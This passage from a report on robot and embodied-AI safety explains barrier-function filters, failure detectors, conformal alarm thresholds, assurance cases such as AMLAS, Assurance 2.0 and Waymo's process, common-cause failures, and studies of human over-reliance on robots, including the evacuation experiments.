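For example, let *h* be the gap to a person minus a margin of 0.5 metres, and let α(*h*) = *h*. Driving towards a stationary person at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *h*. At a gap of 1 metre the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and at a gap of 0.5 metres it may not approach at all. If the learned controller outputs an approach speed of 1.2 metres per second at a gap of 1 metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5. If the controller's output would move the robot away from the person, the filter leaves it unchanged.

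The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a real robot, *h* must allow for the delay and the braking distance. The guarantee also requires that the robot always has a permitted command, that it moves as the equations predict, and that the positions used to calculate *h* are correct.

### A safety layer for robot arms

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a filter of this kind to a vision-language-action model without retraining it. A second AI model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate it. Software then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in two ellipsoids, and the filter adjusts the model's commands to keep the ellipsoids apart. The researchers tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects placed near the target or directly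 in the arm's path:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, gripper moves without rotating | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Task completed, gripper moves without rotating | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| No collision, full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, full movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |

This is a large improvement, and the filter's calculation takes only 0.36 milliseconds per step. Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid completely encloses it. With full movement, there was still a collision in 31% of episodes. The researchers attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the software picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm sometimes hit things.

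The completion figures include tasks that the robot finished after a collision, so they don't show how often it succeeded safely. The filter can also steer the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, where the model may behave erratically. On the longest tasks with full movement, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Another approach is to train the model itself to be safer. Hu and colleagues cite SafeVLA, which does this through reinforcement learning, rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones. They object that retraining is expensive and that penalties discourage unsafe actions without preventing them. Training may still reduce dangers that nobody has written into a filter, such as putting a knife down near a child, so a robot maker has reason to use both training and filters.

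### Setting an alarm with conformal prediction

To use a barrier function, engineers must define danger in terms of positions and speeds. Many failures, such as a slipping grasp, are hard to define that way. Researchers therefore build detectors that score how abnormal each robot run looks and sound an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold.

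To get a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, engineers can follow these steps:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that they didn't use to train the detector, and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold, and sound the alarm if a new run scores higher.

This works because a new successful run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 if nothing distinguishes that run from the other 99. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5% chance. For *n* calibration runs and an error rate δ, engineers take the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With fewer than 19 runs, that rank is higher than *n*, so they can't set a useful threshold for a 5% error rate.

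The method doesn't require a theory of how the robot works or how the scores are distributed, but the runs must be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the hospital calibrates the alarm by day and then dims the lights at night, ordinary runs may all look more abnormal. Half of them could exceed the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 50%. An update to the robot's software can have the same effect.

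Even without any shift, the 5% is an average. Suppose 90% of runs take place on adult wards, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 10% on the children's ward, with a rate of 23%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, as guaranteed, but nurses on the children's ward get a false alarm in nearly a quarter of runs.

More seriously, calibrating on successful runs controls only false alarms. The detector could miss every failure and still meet the guarantee. Engineers could limit missed failures by collecting 99 failed runs and setting the threshold at the 5th smallest score, but few hospitals would accept 99 failures around patients. A new kind of failure also wouldn't be exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

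### How well failure detectors work

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. The researchers noticed that these signals look similar when the model is failing, even on different tasks, so they trained a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise the pattern. They measured how often the detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the two versions of the detector averaged 81% and 82% on familiar tasks and 77% and 78% on new ones, compared with 74% on new tasks for the best competing method.

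The detector is useful but far from dependable, since it ranks more than a fifth of such pairs wrongly on new tasks. *SAFE* also sets the alarm threshold using familiar tasks, so the conformal guarantee doesn't carry over to new ones. Robots most need a detector on unfamiliar tasks, where *SAFE* reports that these models succeed only 30 to 60% of the time, compared with 80 to 90% on familiar ones.

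Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) developed FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. It learns only from successful runs and combines two signs of trouble. The first is unfamiliar camera images, which they detect by training one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network copies well on images like those in its training data and badly on others, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image.

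The second sign is apparent uncertainty about the next movement. FIPER has the robot's model generate many possible next movements and measures how scattered they are. A robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right isn't necessarily in trouble, so the measure rises when the movements don't form clear, separate options, not simply when they differ.

FIPER sounds an alarm only if both signs persist for a short time. This avoids alarms about unfamiliar scenes that the robot can handle. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than the methods Römer and colleagues compared it with. But it therefore gives no alarm when a robot confidently does the wrong thing, however unfamiliar the scene. The evaluation used models trained for particular tasks, so it doesn't show how well FIPER would work on a robot that accepts any instruction.

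Both detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, so they count a task completed unsafely as a success. If the 99 calibration runs include deliveries in which the robot shoved a patient aside, the engineers will have set the alarm to treat shoving as normal.

Another problem is that most alarms can be false when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails once in 100 runs, and its detector catches 80% of failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the detector will catch eight of the ten failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The hospital may accept this if the robot just pauses at each alarm, but a nurse who has to come and check each time may soon respond more slowly.

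### Safeguards that don't need to recognise people

Suppose the delivery robot's detector doesn't recognise a child in a costume who is sitting on the floor. A Simplex monitor that relies on the same detector measures the gap to the wall behind her and leaves the learned controller in charge. A barrier function calculated from that gap is well above zero. A failure detector may or may not flag the image as unusual. The robot can therefore hit her even though the monitor and the filter work exactly as their designers proved they would.

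During operation, nobody supplies the correct answers, so a monitor can't check the detector's answers directly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how engineers can check them indirectly, by comparing two sensors, applying knowledge of the physical world, or looking for inconsistencies over time. If the detector marks a person in ten successive images but not in the eleventh, the monitor can treat the person as still present. This check doesn't help the child, because the detector never marked the child in any image.

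Safeguards that don't have to recognise anyone are more dependable. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, so it can stop the robot for a child in a costume as well as for a trolley, though it can miss clear glass or an arm stretched out above the beam. A bumper that cuts the motor works only after contact, so the hospital also has to limit the robot's speed and weight enough to make that contact harmless. On the children's ward, it could cap the speed at 0.3 metres per second. Even with the longer delay of 0.6 seconds, the robot would stop in about 20 centimetres.

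Such limits slow the robot, and they also cause needless stops because a scanner can't distinguish a child from a curtain. A second camera-based detector would delay the robot less, but it might miss the same child as the first.

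## Assurance cases: combining the evidence into one argument

A hospital might have several months of records from its delivery robot, results from staged tests, a proof about the robot's brakes, and a laser scanner that stops it when anything is in its path. Each provides part of what the hospital wants to know. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Because the supplier has to write down how each result bears on the conclusion, other people can look for a step that fails.

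### A small case for the delivery robot

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the safety consultancy Adelard, define the three main parts of an assurance case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence consists of facts, and an argument is the reasoning that shows how the evidence justifies the claim. A case also needs a context, which sets the conditions the claim covers. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

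Suppose the supplier claims the robot is "acceptably safe on wards 1 to 4". That wording is too vague to test, so the supplier and the hospital agree it means that the robot injures someone in a collision on at most one trip in a million. At 200 trips a day, that is about one injury every 14 years. The context of the claim is the current software version, used within the robot's operational design domain.

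The supplier argues that the robot can hit someone only if three things happen together:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone steps close in front of the robot on at most one trip in ten | Observers' counts on the four wards |
| The camera system then fails to stop the robot at most once in 1,000 times | 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, with the scanner off |
| The laser scanner fails to stop it at most once in 1,000 times | 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, with the camera off |

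Multiplying the three rates gives the rate of collisions:

1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Even if every collision injured someone, the injury rate would be a tenth of the limit set in the claim. A full case would also have branches for blocked doorways, spilled medicines and battery fires.

Now suppose the hospital has logged two injuries caused by the robot in 20,000 trips. If the claim were true, we would expect 0.02 injuries in that many trips, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 5,000. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false, and the hospital can't defend the claim by citing 6,000 successful tests. It should stop the robot and find the cause.

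A nurse then notices that everybody in the staged encounters was standing up. Her observation doesn't show that the camera system misses people on the floor, but it removes the reason to believe that the system detects them, so it is an undercutting defeater. The case now has to allow for the camera system missing everyone on the floor. If one encounter in 50 involves somebody on the floor, the system's failure rate could be 2.1%, and the collision rate could be 2.1 per million trips, twice the limit, even if the scanner works as well as before. The supplier can test the system with people on the floor, or the two sides can narrow the claim to wards where patients rarely end up there.

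The last defeater concerns the multiplication. The camera system and the scanner both stop the robot by signaling the same brakes, so one fault might disable both safeguards. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every test result in the table is correct.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three ways to respond to a defeater. People can defeat it, for instance by showing that the log recorded a different machine. They can mitigate it, perhaps by fitting a second brake. Or they can accept it as a residual doubt, in which case whoever approves the robot also accepts the risk.

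### When two safeguards fail together

If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers can estimate the joint failure rate with a simple formula, in which *p* is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the share of failures with a common cause:

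probability that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this comes to 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. The safeguards fail together about fifty times as often as they would if they were independent. The robot's collision rate rises to 5.1 per million trips, five times the limit. At that rate, it has one collision every two or three years instead of one every 137 years.

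Almost all of that total comes from the first term, so the usual improvements help less than people expect. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would cut independent joint failures by a factor of 100, but the total by a factor of only about ten. Adding a third safeguard that relies on the same brakes would hardly change the total. The hospital would gain more from a bumper that cuts power to the motor through its own circuit.

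Brakes are an obvious shared part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant components may also share software, communication links, calibration or power. Measuring how often shared parts make both safeguards fail together would take many tests. To meet its limit, the robot can have a joint failure in at most one encounter in 100,000. By the rule of three, the supplier would need 300,000 staged encounters without a joint failure to show that, a hundred times as many as it ran for either safeguard. Tracing the wiring and cutting the power to each part is quicker, but it finds only the causes that somebody thinks to look for.

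Different pieces of evidence can also have a common cause of failure. If the engineer who planned the staged encounters also built the simulation, and never thought of people on the floor, both tests will miss that case, and good results from both will support the safety claim little more than good results from one.

### From a hazard to a trained model

The sub-claim about the camera system is the hardest to support because that system is learned. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for such components called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through its six stages for a car's stop-sign detector:

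1. Scoping. Engineers start from what the car must do safely and work out what the detector must contribute. In the example, it must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. Requirements. The engineers translate this into measures that suit a trained model. Here the model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. It must keep that score as rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstructions vary.
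3. Data. The pictures must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example pictures come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They add synthetic pictures because too few show heavy rain.
4. Training. Developers record each design choice and the reason for it. They test several candidate models and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.
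5. Verification. Other people test the chosen model on pictures that the developers have never seen, including deliberately hard ones such as half-hidden signs in fog. They can also work out how thick the fog must be before the model falls below its required score.
6. Deployment. The car's own computer may store the model's numbers less precisely, so the engineers run the tests again on that computer. They also plan how to monitor whether their assumptions still hold in use.

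Each stage has an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the claims and evidence. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a system that brakes for pedestrians.

AMLAS's main strength is that a reviewer can trace a number back to the hazard behind it. But if "95% of frames" is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 completely, and the car would drive through the junction at each missed sign. The second stage's list of conditions has 1,728 combinations, and the example asks for pictures of every viable one. Paterson and colleagues say researchers still don't know how to define precise safety measures for learned components, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, or how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

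AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component. A detector can meet all its requirements even if the car's brakes are faulty, so York has published separate eight-stage guidance for the whole system, which Lloyd's Register Foundation describes as sitting above AMLAS. AMLAS is meant mainly for conventional models that learn from labelled examples, not for generative ones, so it doesn't directly fit a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model.

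### Writing down why each step is valid

Adelard's templates start with the whole system. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote them for Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, and they cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. They build every argument from five kinds of step, or "blocks", which the robot's case can illustrate:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "acceptably safe" became one injury in a million trips.
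- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as collisions, blocked doorways and battery fires.
- Calculation works out a value, as the multiplication did.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a result, such as 3,000 staged encounters, to the claim it directly supports.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, for instance when the supplier tested a different robot of the same model.

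Each block has a side claim that explains why its step is valid. For the multiplication, the side claim is that the safeguards fail independently. The supplier's argument went wrong because nobody had written this claim down, so reviewers weren't prompted to ask whether it held given the brakes.

The monitor template divides protection among three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. On the delivery robot, these might check that the corridor is bright enough, the camera is still sending pictures, and the speed is within its limit. Another side claim has to justify the combination, because all three guards can work properly and still leave a danger uncovered.

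Bloomfield and colleagues describe the templates as scaffolding for people's own thinking, not a substitute for it. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a pattern in the wrong place can be dangerous. A robot supplier who copies a car maker's argument may inherit the assumption that stopping is always safe, which is false for a robot holding up a patient.

### Robots and cars that take instructions

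The assurance case for a vehicle that obeys spoken or written instructions needs a claim that older cases lack, because a passenger can tell the vehicle to do something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two argument patterns, one to support the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones.

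Yu and colleagues apply the patterns to SimLingo, a research model that drives using a camera. They consider nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and ask what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. They also list what should happen after a safe instruction, which ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. The top claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", but it applies only to a driving simulator in which other road users behave randomly, so the case doesn't support any claim about real roads.

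It also leaves out ambiguous instructions, instructions designed to trick the model, conflicts between the model's visual and audio inputs, and the handling of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for these. Ambiguous instructions would be routine in a hospital. For example, a robot told to "leave it by the bed" could block a fire door if the bed is next to one.

A model can also accept a dangerous instruction because it misperceives the scene. If a child is behind the vehicle, "reverse" is a dangerous instruction, but a model that doesn't see her will accept it, however good it is at rejecting dangers it detects. Because one network both perceives the scene and decides what to do, the claims "it sees people" and "it rejects dangerous instructions" can fail for the same reason.

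The procedure for building the case also has a weakness. Analysts must find suitable evidence in the system's documents for each lowest-level claim, but the procedure has no step for when there is none. Yu and colleagues expect analysts to look for gaps in the patterns and repair them, but an analyst in a hurry could follow the written steps and attach whichever document comes closest to supporting the claim.

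### UL 4600 and Waymo's safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Its definition, quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), requires a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Bloomfield and colleagues count the standard among the approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. This suits new technology but leaves a lot to the developer. Under UL 4600, something is acceptable if it is sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case, so two robot makers could both follow the standard and accept different injury rates.

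The 2023 paper by Waymo staff describes how the company builds its own assurance case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", and the argument divides hazards into three classes: architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its equipment, behavioural ones from how it drives, and operational ones from running the service. For each method of evaluation, Waymo states a criterion, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence of meeting it. The criterion needs justifying because a robotaxi that passes a test may still be unsafe if the pass mark is too low.

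*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software. One compares predicted crash rates with human drivers', and another checks the car's responses in staged conflicts against those of a modeled driver who is attentive and unimpaired. Others cover cybersecurity, road rules, improper stops, cyclists and pedestrians, and rare situations that could cause severe injuries. Committees of senior staff review the results, and then an internal Safety Board makes the decision. The Board can approve a release but limit the miles, the cities or the speed of the rollout.

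Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement, because it thinks the risks can't currently be added up into a single number. No criterion formally outranks the others. Using judgement is defensible, since a very good crash rate shouldn't cancel out a serious security hole, but outsiders can't reproduce the decision. They also can't check the pass marks, which Waymo leaves out of the 2025 paper. The 2023 paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper".

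Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, although compliance with road rules is one of the twelve criteria. The pass mark may have allowed for such errors, which would make it a bad criterion, or the tests may have included too few school buses to reveal them, which would make the evidence weak. These problems would need different remedies, but without the missing numbers, a reader of the published method can't tell which one occurred. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

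### How sure the argument should make anyone

An assurance case can be weak even when each part of it is convincing. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of ten sub-claims, and the top claim requires all ten to be true. If her doubts are unrelated, she should be only about 60% sure of the top claim, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. She can be 95% sure if the sub-claims would all fail together, but only 50% sure if no two would ever fail together.

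One response is to attach probabilities only where people can measure something. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the claim is that the true distance is less than 2 metres. A second, simpler model uses the network's estimates, the aircraft's earlier position and a check for unusual images to calculate the probability that the claim is true now and over the next two seconds. In one simulated run, this probability was about 95%. If the probability of being 2 metres or more off the line reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds and the aircraft can slow down or stop.

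In simulated taxiing under an overcast midday sky, the network's own estimates identified only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was too far out. The probability model identified 99% of them, but it raised false alarms in 20% of the moments when the aircraft was within the limit. The 30% threshold was an engineering judgement about how to balance the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The method applies to only one measurable property at a time. Asaadi and colleagues object that earlier attempts to calculate confidence for a whole argument relied on subjective numbers that are hard to check.

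In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby require a justified belief to be indefeasible, which means roughly that no new information anyone can realistically foresee would overturn it. They want arguments to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. "The robot did well on wards 1 to 4, so it will be safe on ward 5" is not deductive, but it becomes deductive if the supplier adds the claim that ward 5 is like the others in every way that affects safety. A reviewer can then go to ward 5 and check that claim.

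*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the three perspectives that Assurance 2.0 combines. Assessors look at the positive case for the claim, then at the defeaters, and finally at the remaining doubts, which someone must explicitly accept. The share of defeaters resolved, a measure proposed earlier, is a poor guide. If a team has resolved nine out of ten, the tenth might be as minor as a misspelled label or as serious as a failure to see children. A team that searches harder will also find more defeaters and may get a worse score.

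The weak point of Assurance 2.0 is that "no unresolved defeaters" can only mean that nobody knows of any. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby also leave practitioners to decide how strong the evidence must be. The two approaches work best together. The hospital can estimate the camera system's failure rate, but it needs to search for defeaters to discover that nobody tested the system on people lying down.

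### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. Favarò and colleagues summarise the worry in the 2023 paper as being that developers write the case after the fact and include only favourable information.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. A hospital could easily make the same assumption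 about a robot after six months without an incident.

Defenders reply that a good method makes people look for evidence that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 requires actively searching for defeaters, including counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. For the delivery robot, the hospital could pay a second team to write the strongest case for removing it from the wards. That team would probably think of people on the floor before the supplier did.

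Waymo assigns its safety case to writers who did not develop or run the methods that the case evaluates. The owners of those methods check that the descriptions are correct, and a third reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers evaluate their own work, but everyone involved works for Waymo and may want the release to go ahead.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Paterson and colleagues note their long use in aerospace, railways, defence and nuclear power, but those industries also have inspections, licences and strict design rules, so their safety records can't show how much the cases contributed. There is better evidence that building a case helps people notice safety problems. When one team applied AMLAS to an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as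 unsafe treatment. Deploying a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazards that nobody had identified at the design stage, including one in which the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The developers then revisited their hazard analysis. None of these examples has a comparison group, so they can't show how many injuries the method prevents.

### Grading the claim from T0 to T5

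A buyer who compares several robots may want something shorter than a full case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, each of which describes how strong a claim the evidence supports. The hospital examples here are illustrations:

| Level | What the evidence supports | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| T0, none | No claim about deployment | A humanoid known only from its maker's videos |
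| T1, constrained | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision | An arm that sorts sample tubes behind a barrier while a technician watches |
| T2, partial | Selected skills, with a person ready to take over | A robot that opens doors and uses lifts with a porter nearby |
| T3, conditional | A complete task in tested conditions, with the robot asking for help in time | The delivery robot on its four tested wards |
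| T4, high | Several tasks, with safe handling of foreseeable failures without immediate human help | A robot that delivers and lifts, and can set down its load safely after a sensor fails |
| T5, sustained | A claim that people keep valid through updates and other changes | The same robot, with a review of the evidence before every change |

A level applies to a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular place, so the delivery robot might be at T3 on ward 1 and T0 on the children's ward. Assessors look at five things: capability, safety, the reliability of the whole system, the evidence, and how people govern the robot in use. The weakest of the safety-critical ones sets the highest level the robot can have. If a humanoid has T4 skills but its maker has evidence only for T1, it is at T1. This rule is the scheme's best feature, because averaging the five would let an impressive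 demonstration make up for missing tests.

The levels are not a certification scheme, and the proposal leaves numerical thresholds to the standards for each field. Until those thresholds are set, assessors may disagree on whether a robot is T2 or T3, and two T3 robots may injure people at very different rates. A hospital that reads "T3" in a brochure still has to ask for the assurance case behind the rating, starting with which wards, software version and injuries the claim covers.

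## Matching people's reliance to what the system can do

An assurance case is mostly about the machine, but the harm a robot does and the work it saves also depend on when people choose to rely on it. Even if a hospital has a sound assurance case for its delivery robot, one nurse may send the robot to a ward the case doesn't cover, and another may carry every sample herself because she doubts the robot will arrive.

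### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, misuse means over-reliance on automation and disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

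Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. The definition doesn't require goodwill or a commitment, so it avoids most of the philosophers' dispute. Trust in this sense influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A nurse may trust the robot but walk instead because loading the drawer takes longer, or distrust it but use it anyway because nobody else is free. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it.

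Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. But someone can be right about a machine on average and still rely on it at the wrong times. Suppose the robot completes 99% of its trips by day and 81% at night, when the staff dim the lights, and makes the same number of trips in each period. A nurse who always expects a 90% success rate is right on average, but she trusts the robot too little by day and too much at night. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because it hardly responds to a large change in the robot's ability. They also want trust to be specific to a function and a moment. For example, she might trust the robot in corridors but not in lifts, and trust it less once the lights are dimmed.

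### Counting the errors people follow

To measure reliance, researchers can compare what people did with whether the system was right:

over-reliance = wrong outputs that people follow / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs that people reject / all right outputs

Suppose the robot recommends a route for each of 100 urgent deliveries, and 90 of the recommendations are good. Three nurses might respond like this:

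| Nurse | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Rejects ten at random (average result) | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Rejects ten that look wrong to her | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 2% | 20% |

If all three nurses rated their trust in the robot at 90%, they would all look perfectly calibrated, including the one who followed every bad recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues, for the same reason, that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

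A nurse who accepts every proposed route may be acting reasonably. If nothing on the screen helps her tell good routes from bad ones, rejecting some at random would mostly mean rejecting good ones. She should then accept them all or, if a mistake would be serious enough, check them all. A high over-reliance rate may therefore be the fault of whoever designed the screen.

The hospital also needs to know how often the robot is wrong. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and that a nurse follows is the robot's error rate multiplied by the nurse's over-reliance rate. For the most careful nurse, this is 10% × 20% = 2%. If an update cuts the robot's error rate from 10% to 2% but she stops checking, the share is 2% × 100% = 2%, the same as before.

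Published figures on over-reliance can be hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone first decides correctly, then gets wrong advice and switches. This leaves out people who would have made the same mistake alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel: What Drives Delegation and Trust in Human-Computer Cooperative Question Answering?* (2026), AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. Those cases include ones where the AI was also right and couldn't have misled them. If the AI was wrong in only 5% of the cases counted, the teams followed about a third of its errors.

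### The evacuation experiment

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues. They asked 26 people, recruited at Georgia Tech, to follow a robot to a meeting room, without mentioning an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It led 13 people straight to the room but performed badly with the other 13, for instance by entering the wrong room and circling twice.

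The participants then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the researchers meanwhile filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly.

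The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, and tested 42 volunteers in all. In some trials the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room with no visible exit. Even then, most people didn't leave the way they had entered. The participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself.

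The samples are small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has already failed, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. That leaves little doubt that most people would follow it in the same conditions, but the conditions were unusual. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have realised that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Wagner, one of the researchers, adds in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and that few noticed the exit sign, so most were not choosing the robot over the sign.

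Following the robot also wasn't clearly a mistake, because in the main experiment it pointed to a real exit. The 26 participants therefore showed that people can keep relying on a robot after it has failed, but not that they would follow a wrong instruction. The dark room is the better test of over-reliance, but only six people took part in the trials with incorrect guidance, according to Wagner's slides.

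People reacted in the opposite way when the same laboratory used a computer maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants chose in each of two rounds whether a robot should guide them out. After poor guidance in the first round, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and those who reported less trust were much less likely to use the robot again. The robot may have seemed more authoritative in a smoky hallway than on a screen. Another possible explanation is that the maze players were explicitly offered the choice of going alone, whereas many people in the hallway may not have noticed an alternative.

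A later live experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed robots to a distant, less familiar exit. This makes it less likely that the 2016 result was a fluke of a small sample, but it doesn't show what people do in a real fire. Wagner warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to real fires.

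### Whether people rely less on a robot that fails

In calmer settings, people do respond to failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked on construction-style tasks with a robot that was made to fail. After one failure, 90% were willing to let it try again, compared with 63% after two. These people had time to think and had seen the robot fail at the job they were about to give it. In the evacuation, the robot had failed earlier on a trip to a meeting room, and the participants may not have thought that relevant to a fire.

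Suspicion doesn't always change what people do. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Many participants were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation when they suspected that it was malfunctioning or that somebody had interfered with it. Wagner's slides describe a similar result from an experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. A questionnaire about trust could miss this, because people who report doubts about a robot may still do what it asks.

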